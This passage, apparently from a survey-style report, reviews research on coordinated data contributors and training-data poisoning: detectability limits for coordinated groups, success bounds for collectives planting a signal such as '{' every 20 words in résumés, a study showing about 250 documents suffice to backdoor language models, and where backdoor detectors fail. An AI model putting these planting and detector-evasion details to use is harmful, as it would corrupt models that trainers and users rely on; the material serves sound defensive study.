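In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) ask how strong this kind of resemblance must be to be detectable. They study social media accounts, but most of the mathematics applies to any contributors whom a trainer can compare in pairs.

Take two accounts that both shared the same post. Iannucci and colleagues measure how far apart in time the two accounts acted. They then redraw the times at random 100 times, using a null model, which is a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they acted independently. The p-value is roughly the fraction of these redraws in which the accounts were at least as close together as they really were. After combining the p-values for all the items that the two accounts have in common, they calculate a score for the pair:

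Y = −log p − 1

If the null model is right, an independent pair is equally likely to have any p-value between 0 and 1, so its score has mean 0 and variance 1. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.3, while 0.05 gives 2.0 and 0.001 gives 5.9. Pairs inside a coordinated group have a higher average score, μ, called the signal strength. The researchers assume that these pairs' p-values follow a Beta(λ, 1) distribution, which makes small values more likely when λ is below 1 and gives μ = 1/λ − 1. For this family of distributions, summing −log p over a known set of independent pairs gives the most powerful test of whether the set is coordinated.

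A signal can be strong on average and still go undetected in most pairs. Among independent pairs, 5% have a p-value below 0.05. That share rises to about 10% when μ is 0.31 and about 22% when μ is 1.

The scores fill a table with one row and one column for each of the n accounts. If k of the accounts coordinate and are listed first, their scores form a k × k block of raised values in one corner. The trainer doesn't know which accounts to list first, so the raised values are scattered across the table. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, and only 4,950 of them are within a coordinating group of 100.

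### Three tests

The sum test adds up every score in the table, counting each pair once. Without a group, the total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of pairs, or about 7,071 for 10,000 accounts. A group raises the mean by μk(k − 1)/2. Iannucci and colleagues set the test's limit where this increase equals one standard deviation:

μ_sum = √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

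The exhaustive test tries every possible group of k accounts and keeps the highest total. It must allow for the fact that the best of many random groups will score well by luck, which gives a limit of

μ_scan = 2√(log(n/k)/(k − 1))

There are more than 10^241 ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000, so nobody could run this test. It is useful as a benchmark for what someone with unlimited computing power could detect from the data.

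The spectral test avoids the search by letting accounts belong to the group to different degrees. It gives each account a weight, with the squares of all the weights adding up to 1, multiplies each entry in the table by the weights of its two accounts, and finds the weights that make the total as large as possible. This maximum is the table's largest eigenvalue, and a computer can find it quickly. Random scores alone produce a value of about 2√n, or 200 for 10,000 accounts. A strong enough group raises it to about μ(k − 1) + n/(μ(k − 1)). For 100 members with a signal of 2, that is about 249. The test works only if μ(k − 1) is greater than √n, so its limit is

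μ_spec = √n/(k − 1)

Iannucci and colleagues also derive a limit below which no test is reliable. They add a test's false positive rate to the rate at which it misses a real group. A detector that never raises an alarm has a total of 1. The proof considers two groups of size k chosen at random and the number of accounts, K, that they share. If the average of (1 − μ²) raised to the power −K(K − 1)/2 is at most e, every possible test has a total error of at least 1 − ½√(e − 1), or 0.34. To a good approximation for large n, this happens when μ is below

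μ_IT = the smaller of √(2 log(n/k)/(k − 1)) and √2·n/k²

The first expression applies to small groups and the second to large ones. For 10,000 accounts, the four formulas give these limits:

| Limit on the signal strength μ | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No test is reliable below | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Exhaustive test | 0.43 | 0.096 |
| Spectral test | 1.01 | 0.100 |
| Sum test | 1.43 | 0.014 |

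### Impossible, hard and easy

Iannucci and colleagues call detection impossible below μ_IT, easy above the lower of the spectral and sum limits, and hard in between. For a group of 100 among 10,000 accounts, detection is impossible below about 0.31, hard up to about 1.01, and easy above that. By these formulas, the hard range disappears once a group has about 300 members. For a group of 1,000, both boundaries fall to about 0.014.

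Larger groups are much easier to detect because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of members, so a group ten times larger has about a hundred times as many pairs. At a signal of 0.014, only about 5.2% of the group's pairs have a p-value below 0.05, compared with 5% of independent pairs, but the group has half a million pairs.

The names of the regimes are somewhat stronger than the mathematics supports. A total error of 0.34 still allows a test with 17% false positives and 17% misses, which could be useful for deciding whom to investigate. At the sum test's limit, the group has shifted the total by only one standard deviation. Reducing both error rates to 5% requires a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations, or a signal of about 0.047 for the group of 1,000.

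The meaning of "hard" depends on the group's size. For groups of at least √n members (100 here), the evidence that fast detection is impossible comes from the planted clique problem. In this problem, any two guests at a large party know each other with probability one half, except that the members of a hidden group all know each other. If the hidden group is much smaller than the square root of the number of guests, nobody knows a fast method for detecting it. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that this remains true after decades of effort, and that many researchers assume no such method exists. If they are right, no fast test can detect a coordinated group of at least √n accounts when its signal is far below the sum test's limit. This result concerns very large n, so it doesn't prove that 1.01 is the exact boundary for 10,000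 accounts.

For groups smaller than √n, the same argument covers only signals much weaker than the spectral limit. For stronger signals below that limit, "hard" means only that the sum and spectral tests both fail, and somebody might find a better fast test. In the example with 100 members, nobody has proved that even unlimited computing power would be enough to detect signals between 0.31 and 0.43.

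Detecting a group is also easier than identifying its members. Suppose the group of 1,000 has a signal of 0.05. The sum of all scores rises by about 3.5 standard deviations, so the trainer can be fairly confident that a group exists. But a typical member's scores total only about 50 more than an outsider's, and such totals have a standard deviation of about 100 from chance alone. The spectral test doesn't help either, because its detection limit is twice this signal. The trainer could distrust the whole data set but would not know whose data to remove.

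### Several kinds of action

Contributors often leave more than one kind of trace, such as shared links, hashtags and replies, and each kind gives a separate table of scores. Suppose there are M kinds, with independent scores and the same signal μ in each. The sum of a pair's M scores has a mean of Mμ inside the group and a variance of M among independent pairs. Dividing the sum by √M returns the variance to 1 and leaves a signal of √M·μ, so every limit on μ falls by a factor of √M.

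With seven kinds of action, the limits for a group of 100 among 10,000 fall from 0.31 and 1.01 to about 0.12 and 0.38. A group with a signal of 0.4 in each kind would be hard to detect from any one kind but easy to detect from all seven together. Iannucci and colleagues checked the exhaustive test in a small simulation with 30 accounts and up to 256 kinds of action. The signal the test needed fell slightly faster than the formula predicts, and was closest to the prediction for the largest groups.

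The gain shrinks, and can disappear, if the group coordinates in only some kinds of action. If it coordinates in r of the M kinds, the combined signal is rμ/√M. With seven kinds, the group must coordinate in at least three for the combined signal to be stronger than the signal from one of those kinds alone. If a campaign synchronises only its hashtags, it becomes harder to detect when the trainer includes the other six kinds, which add only noise. In the researchers' data on real campaigns, different members were active in different kinds of action, and the gain was smaller than √M.

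### When the assumptions fail

The limits assume that the scores of different pairs are independent, but Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that pairs with an account in common are correlated. One very active account may seem suspiciously close to thousands of others. Even a tiny correlation matters because there are so many pairs. If the scores of any two pairs that share an account have a correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation of the sum for 10,000 accounts is about 4.6 times the formula's value. A trainer who set the sum test for 5% false positives would get about 36%.

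They also assume one group whose members all resemble each other equally. Suppose 100 members work in ten cells of ten and synchronise only within their own cell, with a strong signal of 3. Only 450 of the 4,950 pairs carry that signal, so the average over the whole group is 0.27, and both fast tests miss the group. Mistakes by members have a similar effect. If 30 of the 100 members get the rule wrong and leave no signal, only about 49% of the pairs still carry one, and the spectral limit for the remaining 70 rises from 1.01 to 1.45. A group that makes such mistakes is therefore harder to detect, though it presumably also has less influence on the model.

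The assumed shape of the p-values matters mainly for findings that detection is impossible. If detection is easy according to the average score, it remains easy for other distributions with bounded variance, but a finding of impossibility can be wrong for them. Suppose 1% of the pairs in a group of 100 contributors post so nearly in unison that their p-values are around 10⁻¹², while the rest look independent. The average signal is about 0.27, which is in the impossible range. Yet a search for extreme pairs would find these 50 or so pairs immediately, because a trainer would not expect to see even one p-value that small among 50 million independent pairs.

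Gaps in the table have a similar effect. Two accounts that never acted on the same item have no p-value, so Iannucci and colleagues give them a score of 0. These zeros add no noise, so the sum test can detect a weaker average signal than its formula suggests. The spectral test can too, if the gaps are evenly spread. A verdict of "easy" is therefore reliable, but "hard" and "impossible" are only approximate.

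The most consequential assumption is that the null model is correct. People who have never been in contact still react to the same news and sleep at the same hours. If the null model leaves out such shared behavior, independent pairs will have scores slightly above 0. For 10,000 accounts, an average excess of only 0.001 per pair adds about 50,000 to the sum, the same as a real group of 1,000 with a signal of 0.1, so the sum test cannot distinguish the two. The spectral test is less sensitive to this error, since a uniform excess raises the largest eigenvalue only if it exceeds about 0.01. Iannucci and colleagues compared four null models on records of 26 real campaigns and found that the choice of model often changed the regime.

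An excess that affects only some contributors is worse, because it forms a block. Suppose the trainer scores pairs of résumés by how unlikely it is that two independent applicants would use "{" in the same way. Graduates who share a coding school's template will have very low p-values with each other. If there are enough of them, the spectral test will detect the group, because their résumés really are more alike than independent ones would be. To avoid this alarm, the trainer would have to already know about the template and include it in the null model.

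## What coordination and noise do to a trained model: bounds and simulations

A trainer who cannot separate a collective's data from everyone else's may train on all of it. The resulting model depends only on the combined data, not on who supplied which part. How much the collective can achieve depends on its size, how well its members follow their agreed rule, and what other people's data contain. Researchers have studied this with proofs and with experiments in which they wrote the collective's data themselves.

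### A guarantee for one collective

To measure success, Hardt and colleagues add the planted signal to a new example from the base distribution and check whether the model gives it the target label. The success rate, S, is the probability that it does. They prove a lower bound on S for members who can change both their features and their labels. Karan and colleagues restate it in *Sync or Sink* as

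S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

The terms are:

- α is the collective's share of the data.
- ξ is the probability that an ordinary example already carries the signal.
- Δ is the suboptimality gap, which measures how far the target label trails the most likely label among ordinary examples with the signal. It takes the worst case over all the forms the signal can take, and ranges from 0 to 1.
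- ε is the model's error. The model must be the best possible one for some distribution within a total variation distance ε of the mixture.

For a perfect model, ε is 0 and the bound becomes

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ

In the résumé example, about 10 ordinary résumés contain "{" and 125 come from members. The factor (1 − α)ξ/α is the ratio of these two numbers, 0.08. Even if Δ has its maximum value of 1, the collective is guaranteed a success rate of 92%. With 100 members the guarantee is 90%, with 20 it is 50%, and with 10 it disappears. A rare character works so well because the members only have to outnumber the ordinary people who use it, not ordinary people in general.

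A signal such as a "{" after every 20 words takes many forms because résumés differ, and the proof considers each form separately. A perfect model gives each input its most common label in the mixture. The collective succeeds on a form if its own data there outweigh the lead that any rival label has over the collective's label in the ordinary data. The bound comes from adding up the forms where the collective could fail.

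Hardt and colleagues corrected how their bound depends on the model's error, ε, in an August 2024 revision, and the formula above is safe only if ε limits the error on each input separately. A model that ignores the 125 altered résumés and learns everything else perfectly is within 0.005 of the mixture over the whole data set, and the collective fails completely. Yet with ε = 0.005 the formula still gives a guarantee of about 92%. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* avoids this problem by subtracting ε/(1 − ε) from the collective's lead on each form of the signal. A collective with a share of 0.5% then has no guarantee once ε reaches about 0.5%.

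### Adding a second group

Theorem 3 of *Sync or Sink* extends the bound to a mixture with a second group (mistaken members or another collective), which has share α2 and distribution P2. Write X1 for the set of all inputs that carry the first group's signal. For a perfect model, the bound is

S ≥ 1 − (α2/α1) × P2(X1) × Δ2 − ((1 − α1 − α2)/α1) × P0(X1) × Δ0

P2(X1) is the overlap, the fraction of the second group's data that carries the first group's signal. Δ2 is the suboptimality gap in the second group's data, and P0(X1) and Δ0 are the same two quantities for ordinary data. Each further group adds another term of the same kind.

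Suppose 30% of contributors belong to one group or the other. The overlap and gap are both 0.25 for the second group and both 0.01 for the base distribution. The guarantee then depends on how the 30% divides:

| Share that follows the rule (α1) | Share of the second group (α2) | Loss from the second group | Loss from ordinary data | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0004 | 97% |
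| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.0007 | 87% |

Ordinary data have little effect here because they so rarely contain the signal. If a second group directly opposed the first by using the same signal for a different label, its overlap and gap would both be 1. The first guarantee would then fall to about 50% and the second would vanish.

Because of the non-identifiability proof for pooled data, a trainer who sees only the mixture cannot tell which of the two guarantees applies.

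A lower guarantee doesn't have to mean lower success, though. If the signal has only one form, the smaller group in the table puts a weight of 0.1 behind its label. The second group's opposing weight is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0125, so a perfect model gives the target label every time. The guarantee is only 87% because the second group might concentrate its data on a few forms of the signal and outweigh the smaller group on those. A trainer who somehow knew the signal could skip the theorem and measure the success rate directly by inserting "{" into some test résumés.

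### What mistakes do to a résumé classifier

Karan and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by training DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict jobs from résumés. They used 20,000 résumés for training, going through them five times, and 5,000 for testing. The members' instructions were to insert "{" after every 20 words. Up to half of the members got this wrong, in one of four ways:

- **Random-Subset:** the wrong character in the right places. The character came from a list of four: "!", "?", a full stop and a rare punctuation mark.
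- **Random-Full:** the wrong character in the right places, but drawn from every single character in the model's vocabulary.
- **Displaced-Original:** the right character, but in 5 to 30 random places.
- **Displaced-Full:** a random character in random places.

The researchers ran each condition 15 times. To measure success, they inserted the correct signal into the test résumés and counted how often the model's top prediction was the target job, usually "software developer".

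Mistakes in the labels reduced success the most. In one set of runs, members who used the wrong character also chose a label at random. Success for a collective of 0.5% of the contributors then fell from nearly 100% without noise to below 60% at high noise. When the mistaken members still used the target label, success fell fairly little for collectives of that size or larger.

The kind of mistake mattered mainly for small collectives. Drawing wrong characters from the whole vocabulary did more harm than drawing them from the list of four. Putting "{" in the wrong places did less harm than putting the wrong character in the right places. This fits an earlier finding by Hardt and colleagues that varying the spacing of their character between 10 and 50 words had little effect. A member who scatters "{" at random breaks the rule but still helps the campaign, and a detector that looks for "{"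 exactly every 20 words would miss that member.

A collective making up 0.25% of the training set with 10% noise did better than one making up 0.5% with 40% noise. In a training set of 20,000, about 45 of the smaller collective's 50 members follow the rule, compared with about 60 of the larger one's 100. The larger collective had more members following the rule and still did worse, which means that its 40 or so mistaken members hurt its results.

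Theorem 3 doesn't predict this if one measures the overlap from the text. None of the wrong characters is "{", so the overlap is zero and the mistaken members should hurt the collective no more than if they hadn't taken part. The language model probably generalises, partly treating "!" after every 20 words like "{" after every 20 words, so the random labels that go with the first weaken the link to the second. Applying the theorem would require measuring how similarly the model treats the two patterns, which is harder than counting characters.

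The effect of noise also depended on how common the target job was in the ordinary data. When members changed labels, and for collectives of at least 0.25%, noise did less harm when the target was the rarer "database administrator" than when it was "software developer". When members could change only their text, noise did more harm with the rarer target. Karan and colleagues suggest that a text-only collective cannot add examples of a rare job to the training set, so it has few to work with, and noise dilutes them further.

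In the theoretical part of *Sync or Sink*, r is the fraction of the group that follows the rule, but in the experiments it is the fraction that makes mistakes. An r of 10% therefore means very poor coordination in the theory and good coordination in the experiments, so values of r from the two parts can't be compared directly.

The researchers did not test any detector, so the experiments measure how much mistakes hurt a collective but don't show whether a trainer could recognise the collective. They also drew each mistake independently. Real mistakes probably come in clumps, for example when someone reposts the instructions with a different character and a hundred people copy it. Such a clump would look a lot like a second collective. Karan and colleagues list non-independent noise as future work.

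Noise in other people's data can instead help a collective. Hardt and colleagues found this when members changed only their text. About 10% of the résumés with the target label had to carry the signal before the model consistently included that label among its predictions, and even then the label did not reliably come first. When the researchers replaced the labels of a random fraction of the training data with random ones, even a small fraction dramatically increased how often the target label became the top prediction. With reliable labels, the rest of a résumé gives strong evidence about the person's job, which limits the effect of the planted character. Random labels, which careless annotators can introduce, weaken that evidence.

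### Two collectives that collide by accident

The second group may also be coordinated. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) used the same résumé task with two collectives, each of which inserted a character after every 20 words and changed its members' labels. A collective that succeeded almost every time on its own could fall to a success rate of about 25% when the other was also active.

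As one would expect, two collectives hurt each other when they used the same character for different jobs, but did not noticeably lose anything when they used different characters for the same job. When both the characters and the jobs were different, the outcome depended on which characters they used. With two characters that occurred a few times in the ordinary résumés, the collectives did not hurt each other, and small ones even benefited from each other's presence. They did hurt each other when they used two characters that never occurred there.

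The tokenizer, the software that splits text into the units a language model reads, caused this by converting both unfamiliar characters into the same unit. Each collective thought it had its own signal, but the model received one signal with two contradictory labels. In Theorem 3, the overlap is 0 when measured on the characters and 1 when measured on the units. For two collectives of equal size, the theorem gives an almost perfect guarantee when the overlap is 0 and no guarantee when it is 1.

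This would also confuse a trainer who examined the data after tokenization. They would find one strange symbol, labelled sometimes as one job and sometimes as another, which looks like sloppy annotation. The original text would show two characters, each with a consistent label, which looks much more like two plans.

When the two clashing collectives were the same size, one did better than the other, which needed nearly twice as many members to succeed. Both had followed the same kind of rule, so neither could have predicted the difference from its own instructions.

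Karan and colleagues found similar interference in a simulated film recommender with groups of 10, 20 or 50 users. Some groups promoted a set of films by rating them five stars, and others demoted a set by rating them one star. Two promoting groups helped each other, while a promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other. This happened even though the researchers had built the groups around users with tastes as different as possible. An organiser whose campaign fails therefore cannot conclude that the platform has discovered it, because an unrelated group may have unknowingly spoiled it.

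### What a collective can calculate in advance

The bounds so far require knowledge of the base distribution, which members of a collective don't have. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* shows how members can pool their data and estimate a guarantee before they change any of it. To do this, they need to know the total number of contributors and how well the platform's model fits its data. The guarantee rises in steps as the collective grows because each form of the signal has its own threshold.

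The calculation allows for sampling error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of members. A group's absolute size therefore matters as well as its share of the platform, and 1% of users on a large platform can plan better than 1% on a small one. The paper concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

The allowance makes the guarantee much more conservative than the one Hardt and colleagues derived for unlimited data. In the simplest version of the résumé example, a perfect model learns only whether a résumé carries the signal and then chooses among ten labels. For a guarantee at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 2,350 members out of 25,000, nearly 20 times the 125 in the example. Much of this gap comes from a general-purpose inequality that is loose for rare events, and a sharper inequality would narrow it.

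*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* extends this approach to any number of groups. For each form of the signal, it calculates the collective's lead:

lead = own support − conflict with other collectives − conflict with ordinary data − allowances for sampling and model error

The guaranteed success rate is roughly the fraction of forms with a positive lead. Each conflict term compares how often the signal appears with a rival label to how often it appears with the target label, and is weighted by the group's share.

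The conflict with another collective can be negative, which means that collective helps. In *Sync or Sink*, the gap is never below zero, so a group that helps counts at best as harmless. Suppose four collectives each have 1% of the contributors. If they all plant the same signal for the same label, they work like one collective of 4%. If they plant unrelated signals, each has only its own 1%. If they all use the same signal for different labels, none of them normally has any guarantee.

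To calculate its lead, a collective needs some information about the others. The framework offers three options:

- A platform or a trusted third party publishes the total conflict from the other collectives, without revealing what each one does.
- The collective assumes that the others behave in some typical way and estimates the conflict from its own data.
- The collective knows only how large the others are in total and assumes that all of them oppose it.

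The last option is always available to a collective that knows this total, but it gives the weakest guarantee. It does not distinguish allies from other groups, so it never certifies small groups that could succeed together. The first option is the most accurate, but it requires knowing which data belong to which collective, which a trainer with one mixed data set does not know. Such a trainer could still publish how often each label occurs with a given signal in the whole data set. That would be enough for a perfect model, which depends only on those totals, but the collective would have to tell the platform which signal it was asking about.

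The framework also relies on the neutrality assumption, which is that members' data looked like everyone else's before they changed it. This lets members treat their own data as a sample of the base distribution. The assumption holds automatically in a simulation that picks members at random, but fans of one singer or graduates of one coding school are unlikely to be a random sample of a platform's users. If the assumption fails, the bounds still hold with correction terms that grow in proportion to how unusual the members' original data was.

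When neutrality fails, the trainer has a problem too. Part of the difference between the members and everyone else existed before the members agreed on anything, so a trainer who attributes the whole difference to coordination will overestimate what the collective did.

In tests of the bounds on trained models, two collectives with a combined share of 30% altered either synthetic data or US Census data, in 30 configurations of each. Gradient-boosted trees always met or exceeded the guarantee. Logistic regression, a simpler type of model, fell short in 2 of the 30 synthetic configurations, where it was too simple to fit the data well and so broke the assumption about model error. The guarantee was too weak to be informative in 8 of the 30 synthetic and 9 of the 30 Census configurations. The collectives' combined share was also far larger than the shares in the résumé experiments, so these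 results give little information about groups of a few hundred people on a large platform.

### A campaign that leaves quality intact

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that a successful collective would make a company's product noticeably worse. The paper studies fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. Each fan adds the song once to an existing playlist and changes nothing else.

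The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, and trained it on one million playlists from Spotify users in the United States. They simulated collectives that controlled between 10 and 20,000 playlists. They measured success as the fraction of test playlists for which the model recommended the song, then divided this by the collective's share of the playlists to get the amplification. An amplification of 1 means the song appears in recommendations about as often as in the training data.

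The song's position in the playlist mattered a great deal. Inserting it at a fixed position near the start had almost no effect. One successful rule was to put the new song directly after the least popular song in each playlist. The training data contains so few examples of what follows an obscure song that a single insertion can change the model's recommendation. With this rule, collectives with as few as 60 playlists could reach an amplification of up to 25. Larger collectives did better by placing the song before popular ones, which concentrated their effort on similar contexts.

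For a collective with 0.025% of the playlists, an amplification of 25 means that the model recommends the song for about 0.6% of test playlists. This is a lot for an unknown artist but a small change in a service's overall output.

Other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. Training on the altered playlists made only a marginal difference on three measures of recommendation quality, and collective members got equally good recommendations. The new song displaced songs of all levels of popularity, with no sign that any particular artist lost out badly. A company that monitors only average quality might therefore see nothing wrong. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner regard the small effect on other users as a virtue, since the fans get what they want with little harm to anyone else.

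Another trace of the campaign is that its song received about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that occurred equally often in the training data. A company could look for songs that are recommended far more often than their popularity would predict. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no such pattern among ordinary songs in their data, and took this as a hint that nobody was using similar strategies when Spotify collected the playlists. But they did not test how well this check detects campaigns. It would probably be less useful against large collectives, whose amplification was closer to 10. Nobody has measured how often it would falsely flag an ordinary song whose fans happen to share an unusual taste.

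A company that doesn't know the rule may learn little from the playlists, because a thousand people who add the same new song look like the audience of a minor hit. If it knew the rule, it could check whether the song kept appearing right after the most obscure song in each playlist.

### More ordinary data may not dilute a rare signal

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a small collective would have a negligible effect on a language model if the training set were large enough, as a company might also expect. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. As is usual, they trained the larger models on more ordinary text, and the largest received more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

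Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models otherwise behaved normally. About 250 altered documents were enough for every size of model they tested, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, where increasing the clean data a hundredfold hardly changed the number of altered examples needed.

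The bound for a single collective helps to explain this. A collective competes only with ordinary examples that contain its signal, so it has to grow with the data set if the signal appears in a fixed fraction of ordinary documents, but not if the signal almost never appears in them. The bound doesn't explain why 250 documents work and 100 do not, since a perfect model would learn a unique signal from a few examples.

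These experiments covered fairly simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage would survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

When the number of altered documents stays nearly constant, detection gets harder as the data set grows, because those documents make up a smaller share of it. The largest model's training set had 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 260 million documents. A detector that found all 250 altered documents and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the others would produce about 260,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

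Such a small number also makes coordination harder to infer. One person can write 250 documents, and a software bug can produce as many by adding the same error to every page of a website. If 250 planted documents can give a model a new behavior, 250 accidental ones might too, although Souly and colleagues tested only planted ones.

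## Tests of detectors that examine single items

A trainer can score each example for how suspicious it looks and discard those with the highest scores. Researchers usually test such detectors by altering some examples and counting how many the detector finds. The rest of their data is usually a standard benchmark, so a good result shows that the detector can tell altered examples from typical ones, but not that it can tell examples altered by a collective from examples that follow a coding school's template.

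Most existing detectors rely on one of the four assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues identified. This is how each would go wrong with résumés:

| Assumption | Ordinary résumés it would flag | Coordinated résumés it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Altered examples lie apart in the model's internal representation | Those made with one school's unusual template | Those with a signal too faint, or senders too few, to form a separate group |
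| The trigger has a known form, such as an odd character | Those with foreign names or technical symbols | Those written in an agreed style |
| Altered examples do not help accuracy on clean data | Those with wrong labels, or with a job title that has just changed its meaning | Those of real developers who add "{" and keep their true label |
| Genuine features occur in more examples than a collective can alter | Those from a rare profession | Those of a collective larger than the trainer allowed for |

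### Examples that lie apart inside the model

Before a neural network chooses a label, it turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training amplifies a trigger in these numbers, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the planted label. Their detection method has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any altered examples.
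2. Take the examples with one label and record each one's representation, R(x), from a late layer of the network.
3. Subtract the average representation for that label, R̄.
4. Find the direction, v, in which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction: ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the trainer thinks could be altered. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on what is left.

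Tran and colleagues prove that this direction separates two groups almost completely if their averages are far enough apart. If the smaller group makes up a fraction ε of the examples, and neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction, a distance of σ√(6/ε) is enough. For a group of 5%, that is about 11σ. The 125 members in the résumé example make up about 1% of the résumés labelled "software developer", so the proof would require about 24σ, though a smaller distance may be enough in practice. The proof doesn't depend on who produced either group, so it also applies to a genuine minority of the same size and distance.

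The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added a mark, sometimes a single pixel, to 250 or 500 images of one kind of object and relabeled them as another. In 32 of 36 runs, fewer than ten altered images were left after the removal step, and the trigger then had almost no effect on the retrained network. In the worst run, 57 of 250 were left. The trigger had also been least effective in that run before the removal step, so the method seems to have the most trouble with weak signals.

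Most of the images that the published algorithm removes are clean. When it is set to allow for at most 250 altered images, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, so its precision is below 7%. It would remove just as many from a data set that nobody had altered. This hardly matters to an engineer who wants a safe model and can spare the images, but it makes the removed images very poor evidence of who altered what.

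Tran and colleagues also tested whether variety among clean images would hide the altered ones. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and planted marked cars in it. The method found every marked car, but cats and dogs each made up about half of the class's clean images. A harder test would include a genuine group as small as the planted one and count how many of its images the method removed.

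Recent work such as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the method, but it has performed worse in other researchers' tests. Khaddaj and colleagues tried it on eight versions of CIFAR-10 with planted triggers. In three of them, the retrained model correctly labelled only 13% to 31% of test images with the trigger, compared with about 85% of clean images. This may be partly because they had altered more images than Tran and colleagues did, between 750 and 5,000.

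### Triggers of a known form

Some detectors look for a property that the trigger should have. One, scaled prediction consistency, multiplies an image's brightness by each whole number from 2 to 12 and checks how often the model's label stays the same. A strong trigger should keep the label the same even as the rest of the image washes out.

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, described cases where the detector fails. It flags clean images of dark objects, which keep their labels because the objects are still recognisable when brightened. It misses altered images whose trigger disappears when the pixels reach maximum brightness, or blends into the background. When the trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole image, altered and clean images got nearly indistinguishable scores. Pal and colleagues improved the detector by first estimating which part of each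 image holds the trigger, but their method still assumes that the trigger survives brightening and ordinary objects don't.

For text, a defence called ONION deletes words that make a sentence less predictable. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *GradSentry* on a language model trained with four sets of questions and answers, with a tenth of the examples altered. When the trigger was a meaningless fragment such as "cf", ONION cut its success rate from 85% to 6% on one set but left it above 90% on the other three. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the success rate stayed above 90% on all four, since no single word was out of place. ONION also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 8 to 25 percentage points, presumably because the unusual words in a question are often the names the question is about.

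### Examples that do not help the model

A trainer can also check whether an example helps the model learn the rest of the data, without looking for a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues tested one such method, inverse self-paced learning, on their eight versions of CIFAR-10. In seven of them, the model trained on the filtered data correctly labelled at least 82% of images containing the trigger. In the eighth, where a tenth of the training images carried a trigger but had correct labels, the figure was only 71%. This failure is to be expected, because a correctly labelled picture of a cat is useful for training whether or not it contains a trigger.

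A simpler filter discards examples with a high loss, which are those whose answers the model predicts badly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on three language tasks and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered example scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The filter scored 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, so it ranked the examples almost exactly backwards, because the model found the altered examples easier than the clean ones. A filter on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is, had a similar problem because the altered questions were more predictable than ordinary ones.

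Reversing the filter would have worked here, but a trainer cannot know the right direction in advance. Honest mistakes usually have a high loss because they contradict the rest of the data. A trainer who discards high-loss examples may therefore remove these mistakes and keep the collective's examples, which can have a very low loss because they follow a consistent plan.

The assumption that genuine features are common is mostly used to prove guarantees rather than to score individual examples. Khaddaj and colleagues note that, because so many useful features are rare, methods based on this assumption can guarantee protection against only small numbers of altered examples before accuracy suffers.

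### Looking for the strongest feature

To turn their strongest-feature assumption into a detector, Khaddaj and colleagues use four definitions:

- A **feature** is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square".
- Its **support** is the set of training examples that have it.
- Its **output function**, g(k), is the average output on examples with the feature, for models trained on exactly k other examples with it.
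- Its **strength** is the slope of this function, s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The output here is the margin, which is the model's score for the example's given label minus its highest score for any other label.

To demonstrate this, the researchers put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and gave them all the same label. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, so the number of altered images, k, varied by chance from model to model. For each image and each value of k, they averaged the margins of the models that had not trained on that image. The average margin rose steadily with k for images with the square and did not change with k for the others.

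A trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate this directly, so the detector uses the trained models to estimate, for every pair of images, how much training on the first raises the margin on the second. A feature's strength is roughly the average effect that its supporting images have on each other, minus the average effect that all other images have on them. The images that support the strongest feature of a given size are therefore the group of that size whose members most raise each other's margins.

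There are far too many groups to check them all, so the algorithm starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this improves the total. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scores each image by how often it ends up in the final groups, with smaller groups counting for more. The trainer then removes the 10% of images with the highest scores.

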